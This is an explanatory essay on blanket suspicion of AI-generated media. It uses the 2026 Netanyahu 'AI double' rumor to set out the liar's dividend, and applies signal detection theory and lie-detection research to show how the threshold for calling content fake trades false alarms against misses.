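# Blanket suspicion of AI-generated content and what it costs public knowledge

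## What blanket suspicion is and why it has a cost

Blanket suspicion of AI-generated content is a greater readiness to judge any photograph, recording or text to be AI-generated, whatever the evidence about the particular item. It protects people from some fakes but also leads them to reject real material. This happened in March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel were fighting with Iran. On March 12, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press briefing since the war began, and social media users shared a screenshot in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers. Extra fingers were a well-known flaw of older image generators, and many users concluded that Netanyahu was dead and that his government was broadcasting an AI double. According to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), the phrase "Netanyahu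 is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17.

The briefing was real. Forensic researchers explained that a trick of the light had made part of the palm look like a finger, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP. On March 15 Netanyahu posted a second video, from a café, in which he held up both hands to show his fingers. Doubters now asked why his cup stayed full after a large sip. One detection tool rated the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools reached the opposite result, and the chatbot Grok told a user that it was a deepfake, according to NDTV. But the café published its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched footage from September 2025. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI in the sound or the picture. Two researchers at Northwestern University got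 mixed results from their own analysis, Tuquero notes, so the forensics alone would not have settled the question, and the café's photographs were stronger evidence.

Some people went on doubting Netanyahu's videos even though he has a press office and the American ambassador appeared in the third one. Someone who films a missile strike on a phone has far less to offer as proof. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organization WITNESS, told the Indian fact-checking site BOOM that realistic AI creates "an instant alibi" against genuine documentation of harm to civilians, since a denial needs no evidence beyond the claim that nobody can know what is real. Raising a doubt is much easier than answering it, which takes time and skill. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting," said Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, in an interview about the episode that the lab summarized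 in *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), and not everyone has the means to do it.

### What counts as synthetic, and what counts as blanket

Synthetic content means images, video, audio or text that AI made or substantially altered. Authentic content is what someone recorded or wrote without AI fabrication. The definition says "substantially" because editing runs along a scale. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, put cropping, sharpening and color correction at one end, since these change how a picture looks without changing what it depicts. Removed objects and replaced backgrounds, such as a news photograph with a thinned-out crowd, fall further along. Swapped faces, cloned voices and whole scenes generated from a written prompt are at the far end. Text has the same gray area. De Vos (2026), in *The rise of AI suspicion*, mentions a disputed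 analysis in which one in five randomly chosen Kindle e-books contained more than 25 percent AI-generated text, and it is not obvious whether such a book counts as synthetic.

"Deepfake" is a narrower term than "synthetic". Gazis and colleagues reserve it for media that AI materially helped make and that are realistic enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. An AI drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph is therefore synthetic but not a deepfake.

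Suspicion also comes in two forms. A person may doubt one item because of something about that item, such as wrong lighting, the fact that nobody else filmed the event, or a posting account that is a day old. This kind of doubt can change with evidence. Members of two Reddit communities, r/isthisAI and r/RealOrAI, practice it together, examining one piece of media at a time. De Vos interviewed Jaron Mink, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who, with collaborators, analyzed more than 13,000 of their posts and 222,000 comments. Blanket suspicion is present before the viewer sees the item. It lowers the viewer's threshold, the amount of apparent fakery they need to see before calling something synthetic.

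The Netanyahu affair involved both kinds of suspicion. The sixth finger was a reason for doubt, though an outdated one, because newer generators have largely stopped making that mistake. When that reason failed, many doubters still believed the videos were fake and looked for other evidence, such as coffee that should have spilled, a ring that seemed to vanish, and the shape of his ears. Thompson (2026), in *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated*, explained that a jacket sleeve rides up when a man stretches out his arm. People who treat a shirt cuff as proof probably didn't form their belief because of it. General distrust was not the only cause, though, since some of the people who called the videos fake presumably wanted Netanyahu dead or his government caught lying, and such a wish can have the same effect.

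### Two errors, and which of them is the "alarm"

A viewer judging whether an item is synthetic or authentic can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers pick a signal out of noise, has names for these four outcomes. Tanner and Swets first used the theory in 1954, at the University of Michigan, to study perception, according to *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap*, which applies it to pedestrians crossing the street. Throughout, **the signal is synthetic content**. The examples in the table come from the Netanyahu rumors. Alongside the real café video, a clip circulated of a man resembling the prime minister lying on a heap of rubble. It showed signs of AI generation, as two rescue workers seemed to melt into each other and another disappeared.

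| | Viewer says "synthetic" | Viewer says "authentic" |
|---|---|---|
| **The item is synthetic** | Hit: spotting the rubble clip as AI | Miss: taking the rubble clip for news |
| **The item is authentic** | False alarm: calling the café video a deepfake | Correct rejection: accepting the café video |

"Correct rejection" sounds odd for an act of belief. What the viewer rejects is the idea that the item is a fake.

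The same rumor produced misses and false alarms within days. People shared the rubble clip as evidence that Netanyahu had died, and people dismissed the real videos of him alive. Nobody has established how many people did both, but anyone who did was suspicious only of the evidence that he was alive.

Studies of news often reverse these terms. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, true information is the signal, so a "false alarm" means believing something false and a "miss" means disbelieving something true. A reader who carries the terms from one literature to the other will get the findings backwards. The same confusion can occur within a single paper. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* treats false news as the thing to detect, and on that definition participants recognized 79.2 percent of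 the false items and only 47.2 percent of the true ones, which makes them seem very suspicious. But the paper also says that its measure for *true* items could take only three values because the test contained just two *false* items, which would make sense only if the measure were about the false ones. If that explanation is right and the definition is wrong, the two percentages swap and the participants were trusting rather than suspicious. The test had only six items, so the percentages are weak evidence either way.

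### Did AI make it, and is it true?

The table and the theory both concern whether AI made a piece of content. News readers usually care more about whether what it conveys is true, and they often can't tell that from whether AI made it.

On October 8, 2026, an attack on the airport in Riyadh destroyed an airliner belonging to the Saudi carrier Saudia. A video of a missile blowing the plane apart then spread online, but Lead Stories' check, *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026), found that the footage was fake; the real photographs show only the aftermath. Someone who believed the video was right that the airliner had been destroyed, but was relying on fake evidence. A harder case followed the February 28 strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. An official Iranian account posted a photograph of a child's backpack covered in blood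 and dust, which AFP judged very likely AI-generated, though children had really died. Chopra quotes a Reddit user who accepted this: "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real." But the image was presented as a photograph, and anyone who wants to deny the strike can now point to a fake.

Authentic footage can mislead just as well. In November 2026 people shared a video of fast-moving red lights in the sky, claiming it showed an incident on November 13 at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk that American forces use. Full Fact established in *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) that the video was older than the incident. During the Netanyahu rumors, users circulated on March 9 what they said was his house after a missile attack. EBU Spotlight, in *False claims of assassinations and fires*, identified the burning building as the World Trade Center in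 2001.

A perfect AI detector would have correctly passed both of those videos, and the viewer would still have been deceived. AFP had published more than 500 debunks of false information about the Middle East war by April 1, 2026, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI, according to Chopra, so at least three quarters did not. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these figures don't measure what people saw overall, but they suggest that "is this AI?" would have been the wrong question to ask about most of the false material AFP dealt with. Suspicion of AI doesn't help a viewer recognize an old video with a new caption. It may even make the caption more convincing, if a viewer who finds no sign of AI takes that as evidence that the caption is true.

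### How the worry arose

Concern about false alarms predates today's AI generators. In July 2018 two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, posted the first version of *Deep Fakes* (2018), a long survey of the harms that fabricated video and audio might do. The *California Law Review* published it in 2019. They restated part of the argument in *Deep Fakes and the New Disinformation War*, in the January/February 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the survey deals with people who believe things that never happened, but at the end it describes an opposite harm. Chesney and Citron called this the liar's dividend, meaning the benefit a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake.

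Suppose that a genuine recording supports an accusation against someone. As the public learns that video and audio can be convincingly faked, the accused can call the recording a deepfake without having to fabricate anything, and more people will find the denial plausible. Teaching people about deepfakes therefore makes false denials more credible, or in the words of *Deep Fakes*, "this dividend flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". Chesney and Citron also described liars who contradict an accusation with a fake of their own, but thought this riskier. They expected bias to make matters worse, since people who dislike what a recording shows would have a respectable excuse to ignore it. They also feared a general loss of trust in news, which would give more room to authoritarian leaders, who gain when truth becomes a matter of whose opinion is most prominent.

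Chesney and Citron based this forecast on reasoning, before experiments had tested whether such denials work. Its weak point is the assumption that people who know about deepfakes will doubt real and fake recordings alike. If learning about deepfakes instead made people better at telling them apart, it would do much less to help false denials succeed. Some later conduct did fit the forecast. When a video showed Emmanuel Macron's wife pushing him, a senior adviser to the French president first suggested to reporters that AI might have made it. The Élysée Palace later acknowledged that the footage was genuine, as RTÉ reported.

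In 2018 the tools were clumsy. Chesney and Citron cited a *New York Times* reporter who needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to produce a semi-realistic face swap. General models have since removed most of that labor, and anyone can now use cheap generators to make images, voices and video in seconds. The volume of output has grown too. Russell (2026), in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, cites a 2025 estimate that AI had generated 52 percent of all articles posted online. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those articles people read, but it gives anyone who hears it some reason to expect more fakes than before.

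### Three answers

One view is that general suspicion does more harm than good. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told AFP that the issue is less that people believe disinformation than "that they see real news and they don't trust it anymore". Cuihua Shen, who studies online misinformation at the University of California, Davis, told Russell that trusting one's eyes used to save effort, and that skepticism as a default burdens individuals with a problem that the platforms ought to handle.

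Others think people should start from doubt. Thomas Nowotny, who leads an AI research group at the University of Sussex, wants everyone to treat photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay". Generators have improved so much that realism proves very little, and making a fake takes less effort than checking one.

The remaining position is that sources matter more than appearances. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, distinguish skepticism, which leads people to reject more items, both true and false, from discernment, the ability to tell them apart. They recommend lateral reading, which means checking a claim against reliable sources instead of studying the item itself. The café's own photographs were evidence of that kind. Lateral reading depends on people being able to agree on which sources are reliable, and Goldstein and Lohn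 concede that trust in American news outlets is already highly polarized.

Nowotny's comparison with hearsay suggests that the last two views are closer than they look. A sensible person doesn't disbelieve all hearsay, but asks who is speaking and how they would know. The sharper disagreement is over the many items that nobody will ever check, where a viewer scrolling past has to lean toward belief or disbelief.

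## How a belief about AI content changes the two kinds of error

Signal detection theory can be used to count the errors that come from leaning toward belief or disbelief. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* traces the theory to a paper on detecting targets by pulsed radar. The theory separately measures how well a person tells synthetic items from authentic ones and how readily the person says "synthetic". People tend to confuse the two when they call someone good at spotting fakes. Someone who comes to believe that AI has flooded the internet may say "synthetic" more readily with no change in their ability to tell the difference.

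### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose a viewer scores every item for how fake it seems. Strange lighting or a voice that doesn't match the lips raises the score. Most authentic items look ordinary, and a few look odd, as Netanyahu's hand did. In the model, the scores of authentic items form a bell curve centered at 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The scores of synthetic items form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two centers is the sensitivity, d′.

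When d′ is 0, the curves coincide, and the viewer can't learn anything about whether an item is fake by looking at it. At d′ = 1, they overlap heavily, and about 16 percent of authentic items look faker than the average fake. At d′ = 3, only about one authentic item in 700 does. Measured values vary with the material. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) reports a d′ of 1.29 for people watching silent 12-second clips of faces, half of them deepfakes.

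The viewer also has a threshold, x∗, and says "synthetic" whenever the score is above it. The area under the synthetic curve beyond x∗ is the hit rate, and the area under the authentic curve beyond x∗ is the false alarm rate. Blanket suspicion moves x∗ to the left, which raises both rates. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms.

Nobody can observe the scores directly, so researchers work backwards from people's answers. Let H be the share of synthetic items that a person calls synthetic, and F the share of authentic items that the person calls synthetic. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

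d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The second quantity, c, is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so c = x∗ − d′/2. A negative c means a lean toward "synthetic" and a positive c a lean toward "authentic". *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) uses both measures this way and reports that training raised d′ by 0.36 without significantly changing c.

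The two measures can diverge widely, as a test of AI models on portraits shows. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people recognized 84.7 percent of the AI portraits and 85.7 percent of the real ones, which works out to a d′ of about 2.1 with almost no bias toward either answer. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2 percent of the fakes but also labeled 68.2 percent of the real photographs AI, so its d′ works out to only about 1.3. Counting only the fakes caught would rank it above the people despite its lower d′.

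### Where the threshold should go

An item with a given score could be an ordinary-looking fake or an odd-looking real item. The heights of the two curves at that score show how typical it is of each kind, and the synthetic height divided by the authentic height is e^(d′x − d′²/2). The odds that the item is synthetic also depend on how common fakes are. If p is their prevalence, the odds before anyone looks at the item are p/(1 − p), and multiplying these by the ratio of heights gives the odds after looking. If a tenth of all items are fake, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so a score has to be nine times as typical of fakes as of real items before the item is as likely to be fake as real.

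Calling the item synthetic is the better choice when those final odds are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for the score gives the best threshold:

**x∗ = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]**

The first term is the midpoint between the curves. If half of all items are fake and both errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint. The best threshold moves to the right, so that more items are believed, when fakes are rarer or false alarms are more harmful.

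*Represented but misread*, a 2026 study of language models that judge whether a text is machine-written, applies the same reasoning about prevalence. According to the study, an ideal observer who is told that 80 percent of texts are AI-generated, rather than 20 percent, should raise the log-odds that any given text is AI-generated by ln 16, or about 2.77, whatever the text looks like.

Because the logarithm is divided by d′, a belief about prevalence matters more when the evidence in an item is weak. Lowering p from a half to a tenth moves the best threshold by 2.2 units at d′ = 1 but only 0.73 at d′ = 3. As generators improve and d′ falls, a viewer who reasons perfectly must therefore rely more on beliefs about the stream and less on the item. At d′ = 0, that viewer can do no better than give every item in a stream the same verdict.

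### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are synthetic, and a viewer with a d′ of 1 considers both kinds of error equally bad. If the viewer believes that half of all items are synthetic, they set the threshold at 0.5. About 31 percent of authentic items fall above that threshold, so the viewer rejects about 278 of the 900. About 69 percent of synthetic items also fall above it, so the viewer catches about 69 of the 100. Only about one in five of the rejected items is synthetic.

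The second viewer correctly believes that a tenth of the items are synthetic, which puts the threshold at 0.5 + ln 9, or about 2.70. This viewer rejects about three real items and catches four or five fakes. The table adds two viewers with the same beliefs but a d′ of 3. All figures are averages.

| Sensitivity | Believed prevalence | Threshold | Real items rejected (of 900) | Fakes caught (of 100) | Total errors |
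|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 278 | 69 | 309 |
| d′ = 1 | 10% | 2.70 | 3 | 4–5 | 99 |
| d′ = 3 | 50% | 1.50 | 60 | 93 | 67 |
| d′ = 3 | 10% | 2.23 | 12 | 78 | 34 |

The false belief triples the number of errors at d′ = 1. But someone who believed everything would make 100 errors in 1,000 items, and the second viewer, whose belief about prevalence is correct, makes only about one fewer. When fakes are fairly rare and hard to recognize, a viewer makes the fewest errors by accepting nearly everything and being fooled by nearly every fake. Many people would find that unacceptable, and they may have a good reason.

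This is because a simple total treats both errors as equally bad. Suppose that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. With p at a tenth, the expression inside the logarithm becomes 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the best threshold is 0.5, where the first viewer put it. Someone who knows the true share of fakes and thinks a miss is nine times as bad therefore behaves like someone who wrongly believes that half of everything is fake. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as nine, the suspicious viewer's errors add up to about 555 units and the trusting viewer's to about 863.

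The suspicious viewer's threshold can be the better one even if missed fakes are given a weight below nine. That viewer catches about 65 more fakes than the other and rejects about 275 more real items, a little over four for each extra fake. Anyone who thinks catching one more fake is worth rejecting that many real items should prefer the suspicious threshold. An accountant who gets a voice message asking for an urgent transfer loses little by doubting a genuine one, because a phone call will settle it. For an investigator with one recording of an attack on civilians, a false alarm may mean that the attack goes unrecorded. The accountant and the investigator could know the same things about AI and still be right to use different thresholds.

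We can't tell from a viewer's answers alone whether their suspicion is mistaken. A low threshold for calling something fake may come from overestimating how common fakes are or from a strong dislike of being fooled, and only the first is an error of fact.

A higher d′ can reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas shifting the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. At d′ = 3, the viewer who believes that half of all items are fake makes 67 errors instead of 309, with fewer of both kinds. The viewer with the correct belief makes 34 instead of 99. Believing the wrong share still roughly doubles the errors, but it adds 33 rather than 210. The higher d′ can come from the viewer getting better at telling real items from fake ones, or from evidence outside the item, such as the café's own photographs of Netanyahu's visit.

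### Do people's judgments follow prevalence?

If people followed the formula and knew how common fakes were, their thresholds would fall as fakes became more common. Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and his collaborators found misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Very common targets have the opposite effect, increasing false alarms and making people readier to report a target, according to a conference abstract by Collins and Schmidt.

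Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts, which often means that weaker results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Still, every value in the range that Caruso and colleagues predict for future studies is a rise in the threshold.

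Josephs and colleagues found the same pattern with deepfakes. Half the clips were fake for one group of about 180 people, and a fifth were fake for another group of about the same size. Viewers learned after each answer whether they were right. When fakes were rarer, the hit rate fell from 73.3 to 54.8 percent. The threshold rose, and d′ did not change significantly. But viewers raised their thresholds less than they should have according to the formula. At a d′ of 1.29, with a fifth of the clips fake and both errors equally bad, a viewer using the best threshold would catch only about a third of the fakes.

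A separate group watched blurred, degraded clips and also caught fewer fakes (65.5 percent), but their d′ fell and their threshold did not move significantly. From the hit rates alone, both groups would have seemed to change in the same way.

One large experiment found the opposite. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) showed each of 1,006 people 20 speeches by Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Some participants saw 4 fabricated speeches and others saw 16. They weren't told the share, and learned only at the end which speeches were real. Participants who saw 16 fakes called both kinds of speech fake less often than those who saw 4, which made them 7.2 percentage points more accurate on the real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on the fabricated ones.

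Feedback may explain the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the researchers cut the share of dots from the blue half of the scale from 50 to 10 percent without telling participants. Participants became more reluctant to say "blue" when they learned after each trial whether they were right. Without that feedback, they became more willing to say it and began to count purplish dots as blue. Their sensitivity stayed about the same.

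Lyu and colleagues suggest that a person without feedback can monitor only their own answers. Someone who notices that they now rarely say "blue" may suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. By the same logic, participants who had just called most of a run of speeches fake might have felt that they were doing so too often. Groh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people don't expect a very high share of fakes and so hold back from calling more speeches fake.

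Neither explanation is firmly established. If people in the group with 16 fakes had become more reluctant to say "fake" over time, their accuracy should have fallen, because most of what they saw was fake. Groh and colleagues found no such change, although 20 speeches may be too few to show one. The effect without feedback also varies between tasks. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, on rounded and bumpy shapes, it disappeared when people had done the version with feedback first. In another study they cite, fingerprint examiners who got no feedback showed no effect of prevalence.

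People scrolling through a feed are more like Groh's participants than Josephs's. They rarely find out whether a video they dismissed was real, so the actual share of fakes in the feed does little to correct their thresholds. Their idea of that share has to come from elsewhere, such as news reports or a few memorable fakes. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes earlier research in which expectations taken from instructions affected people's searches differently from expectations formed through experience. A formula that uses any believed share as its p doesn't account for that difference.

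A related experiment used false news instead of synthetic content. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) had 2,735 Americans rate the accuracy of true and false headlines, about 18 each on average. The share of false headlines ranged from 17 to 83 percent. Participants who saw more false headlines trusted the news less and became overconfident about their ability to judge it. But they did not rate the headlines as less accurate overall, and they told true from false as well as the others did. Altay and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the study had reported that exposure to more false news made people more likely to mistake true news for false. The published abstract no longer contains that result, so the study is weak evidence that seeing more false news lowers people's belief in true news.

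The study does suggest that people's general attitude can become more negative while their judgments of particular items stay the same. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found something similar when it asked people which way they lean if they can't decide whether an image is AI-generated. Among those who had judged everyday images, 70 percent said they would assume AI, as did 89 percent of those who had judged images of special scenarios. Yet the second group had recognized only 39.64 percent of the AI images, and had done better on the real ones. A survey that asks people how suspicious they are may therefore be a poor measure of where their thresholds are.

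### One threshold or several

So far, the model has assumed that each viewer applies a single threshold to everything. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022), in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, used this basic model to measure separately how well people tell real news from fake and their general leaning toward calling news real or fake. Bertram Gawronski, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin and one of the paper's four authors, has since added a third factor, myside bias, which is the tendency to accept more readily whatever fits one's own views. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (2026), by Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, reviews a program of research built on truth sensitivity, the overall threshold and myside bias.

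In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng measure truth sensitivity as d′, the overall threshold as c, and myside bias as the difference between c for claims that go against a person's views and c for claims that agree with them. Their threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs to *accept* a claim, so a low one means credulity, whereas a low threshold for calling content synthetic means suspicion.

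The evidence for treating the factors separately comes largely from four experiments with 2,423 people, reported in *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023). Participants who judged whether political claims were true did so quite accurately. When asked whether they would share the claims, participants were about as likely to choose false ones as true ones, even though they set a higher bar for sharing than for believing. Partisan bias was strong in both tasks. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* concludes from research of this kind that people are fairly good at telling true information from false, and that gullibility is not the main source of inaccurate beliefs.

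With synthetic content, the third factor can distort the other two. A viewer with a d′ of 1 who dislikes a certain politician might have a threshold of −0.5 for videos that make the politician look good and 1.5 for videos that make the politician look bad. This viewer would reject 69 percent of the authentic flattering videos and 7 percent of the authentic damaging ones. If a researcher pooled the answers to equal numbers of both, the two biases would cancel out. The viewer would seem to have no bias and a d′ of only about 0.6, so the researcher could mistake partisanship for a poor ability to spot fakes.

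*Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of this sort in a survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries. In spring 2022 the respondents rated ten statements about Russia's war in Ukraine, some true and some false. They could tell true from false about equally well for pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements. For each kind, a randomly chosen true statement had about a 66 percent chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76 percent. But the respondents' threshold for calling a statement true was much higher for pro-Russian statements, with an average c of 0.66, compared with 0.04 for anti-Russian ones. A positive c means a tendency to call statements false.

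Under the formula, that gap could come from expectations as well as wishful thinking. Someone who expects Russia's side to publish more falsehoods has a reason to demand more evidence from it, just as a viewer who expects more fakes in one stream has a reason to be stricter there. The ten statements also differed in how familiar and plausible they were. So a difference in c shows that people treat two sides differently, but showing that this is unfair takes other evidence.

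### Uneven fakes and undecided viewers

The basic model assumes that both curves have the same width. Researchers often assume this because it makes d′ easy to calculate, as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) does in its study of AI labels. But fakes may well vary more than real items, since some are crude and others nearly perfect. In the baseline test by Josephs and colleagues, viewers caught some deepfakes less than 20 percent of the time and others more than 90 percent.

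Unequal widths would undermine the claim that a change in prevalence moves only the threshold. Suppose the synthetic curve is one and a half times as wide as the authentic one, with its center still at 1. The usual formula would then give a viewer a d′ of 0.83 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.57 at a threshold of 2.70. The viewer would seem almost twice as good at spotting fakes after becoming less suspicious, even though their ability hadn't changed. Researchers can guard against this by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers and computing hits and false alarms at every point on the scale, as Gehle and colleagues did.

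The model also allows only two answers, while in life people can remain undecided. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judged whether the others in an online interaction were AI or human, with the option of answering "not sure". The researchers left those answers out of the hits and false alarms. This is a sensible way to compute d′, but if growing suspicion mainly turns "human" into "not sure", the false alarm rate will not reflect it. There is some evidence that doubt takes this form. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a deepfake of Barack Obama was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them.

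Suppose viewers in the worked example can also answer "not sure," and that leaving a question open is a fifth as bad as getting it wrong. The viewer with a d′ of 1 who knows that a tenth of the 1,000 items are fake does best by answering "not sure" whenever the chance that an item is fake is between 20 and 80 percent. They would suspend judgment on about 85 real items and 38 fakes, miss about 62 fakes and wrongly reject almost no real items. Counting each open question as a fifth of an error, the total is about 87 errors, against 99 without the "not sure" option. This advantage depends on how little harm an open question does. If "not sure" means in practice that the viewer ignores the item, the 85 real recordings are nearly as useless to them as if they had been called fake.

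## What lie-detection research found about suspicious judges

Long before AI could make fakes, psychologists studied a similar problem: how people judge whether someone is lying. In the standard experiment, volunteers watch or hear strangers, some lying and some telling the truth, and judge who is lying. Believing a lie is a miss, like accepting a synthetic item as real, and calling an honest speaker a liar is a false alarm.

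### Slightly better than a coin toss

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, covering 24,483 judges. The judges had no training or polygraph and did not know the speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of about 52 seconds, half of them lies. Judges were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their mean d′ was 0.24, far below the 1.29 that Josephs and colleagues measured for deepfake clips.

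The judges recognized 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. Researchers call this gap the veracity effect, because accuracy depends on whether the message is true. It comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than dishonest. The judges did worse on lies than a coin flip would, but they were still a little more likely to suspect a lie than a truth, since they mistook only 39 percent of the truths for lies.

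Some of the truth bias may come from the speakers. Everyone in these experiments tries to look honest, and Bond and DePaulo point out that the effort seems to work. In the two-curve model, this would shift both liars and honest speakers toward the honest end of the scale, so a judge who never moved the threshold would seem trusting. Nobody has worked out how much of the bias comes from speakers and how much from judges.

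Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and less in how well they could tell lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53). Average accuracy ranged from 31 to 73 percent across studies, but the extreme results came from small studies, which is the pattern chance alone would produce.

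### The Park–Levine rule

Because judges do better on truths than on lies, their overall score depends on how many of each they meet. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, a communication researcher now at the University of Oklahoma, turned this into a formula in 2001:

**overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)**

A trusting judge with Bond and DePaulo's averages recognizes 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies, and a hypothetical suspicious judge has the two rates reversed. Both have the same d′ and differ only in their threshold for calling a message a lie. If a tenth of messages are lies, the trusting judge is right about 60 percent of the time (0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47) and the suspicious judge about 48 percent (0.9 × 47 + 0.1 × 61). The table also includes a judge who believes everything.

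| Share of lies | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge | Believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 48% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 60% | 10% |

Among 1,000 messages with 100 lies, the suspicious judge catches 14 more lies than the trusting one but also disbelieves 126 more honest messages, or nine for each extra lie caught. Accusations from either judge are little better than chance. About 12 percent of the messages the trusting judge calls lies are lies, compared with about 11 percent for the suspicious judge and 10 percent for messages picked at random.

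Experimenters rarely see this difference because they nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths, and the two judges tie in the 50 percent row. Of the 384 groups of judges in the 2006 analysis, 343 judged equal numbers of each. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines those data with this problem in mind.

The rule has held up when researchers varied the share of honest messages. Levine, Clare and colleagues ran three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, whether the judges talked with the speaker or only watched. This suggests that the judges hardly adjusted their thresholds for calling a message honest as that share changed.

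Other researchers dispute the rule. Supporters of interpersonal deception theory, which Buller and Burgoon set out in 1996, hold that people in conversation sense whether the other person is lying. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, defends the view that truth bias makes them insensitive to this. Bond and DePaulo's evidence favors the reply. In the studies that directly compared conversation partners with onlookers, the partners were more trusting but not significantly more accurate.

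A more serious limit is that the rule holds the share of lies fixed. Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars who can choose will lie where people are most trusting, and that people who are better at detecting lies would be lied to less. General suspicion might therefore reduce the number of lies, a benefit the rule leaves out.

### Belief as the default

Levine has built a wider account on these results. It began with an experiment that he and Steven McCornack published in 1990, in which they warned some judges that the speakers might lie. The warning reduced truth bias but did not remove it. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first took truth bias for lazy thinking but later saw it as useful, because communication needs it and most people are honest most of the time.

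Levine's truth-default theory (2014) holds that people normally believe a message without considering that it might be a lie. Something specific has to raise that possibility. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives the examples of a hidden motive, an inconsistency and a warning from a third party. Asking "is this person lying?" also raises it, so experiments that ask this question overstate how watchful people are. Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) describes research assistants who pose as fellow participants. Real participants almost never suspect them, so participants' accuracy at detecting this lie is near zero.

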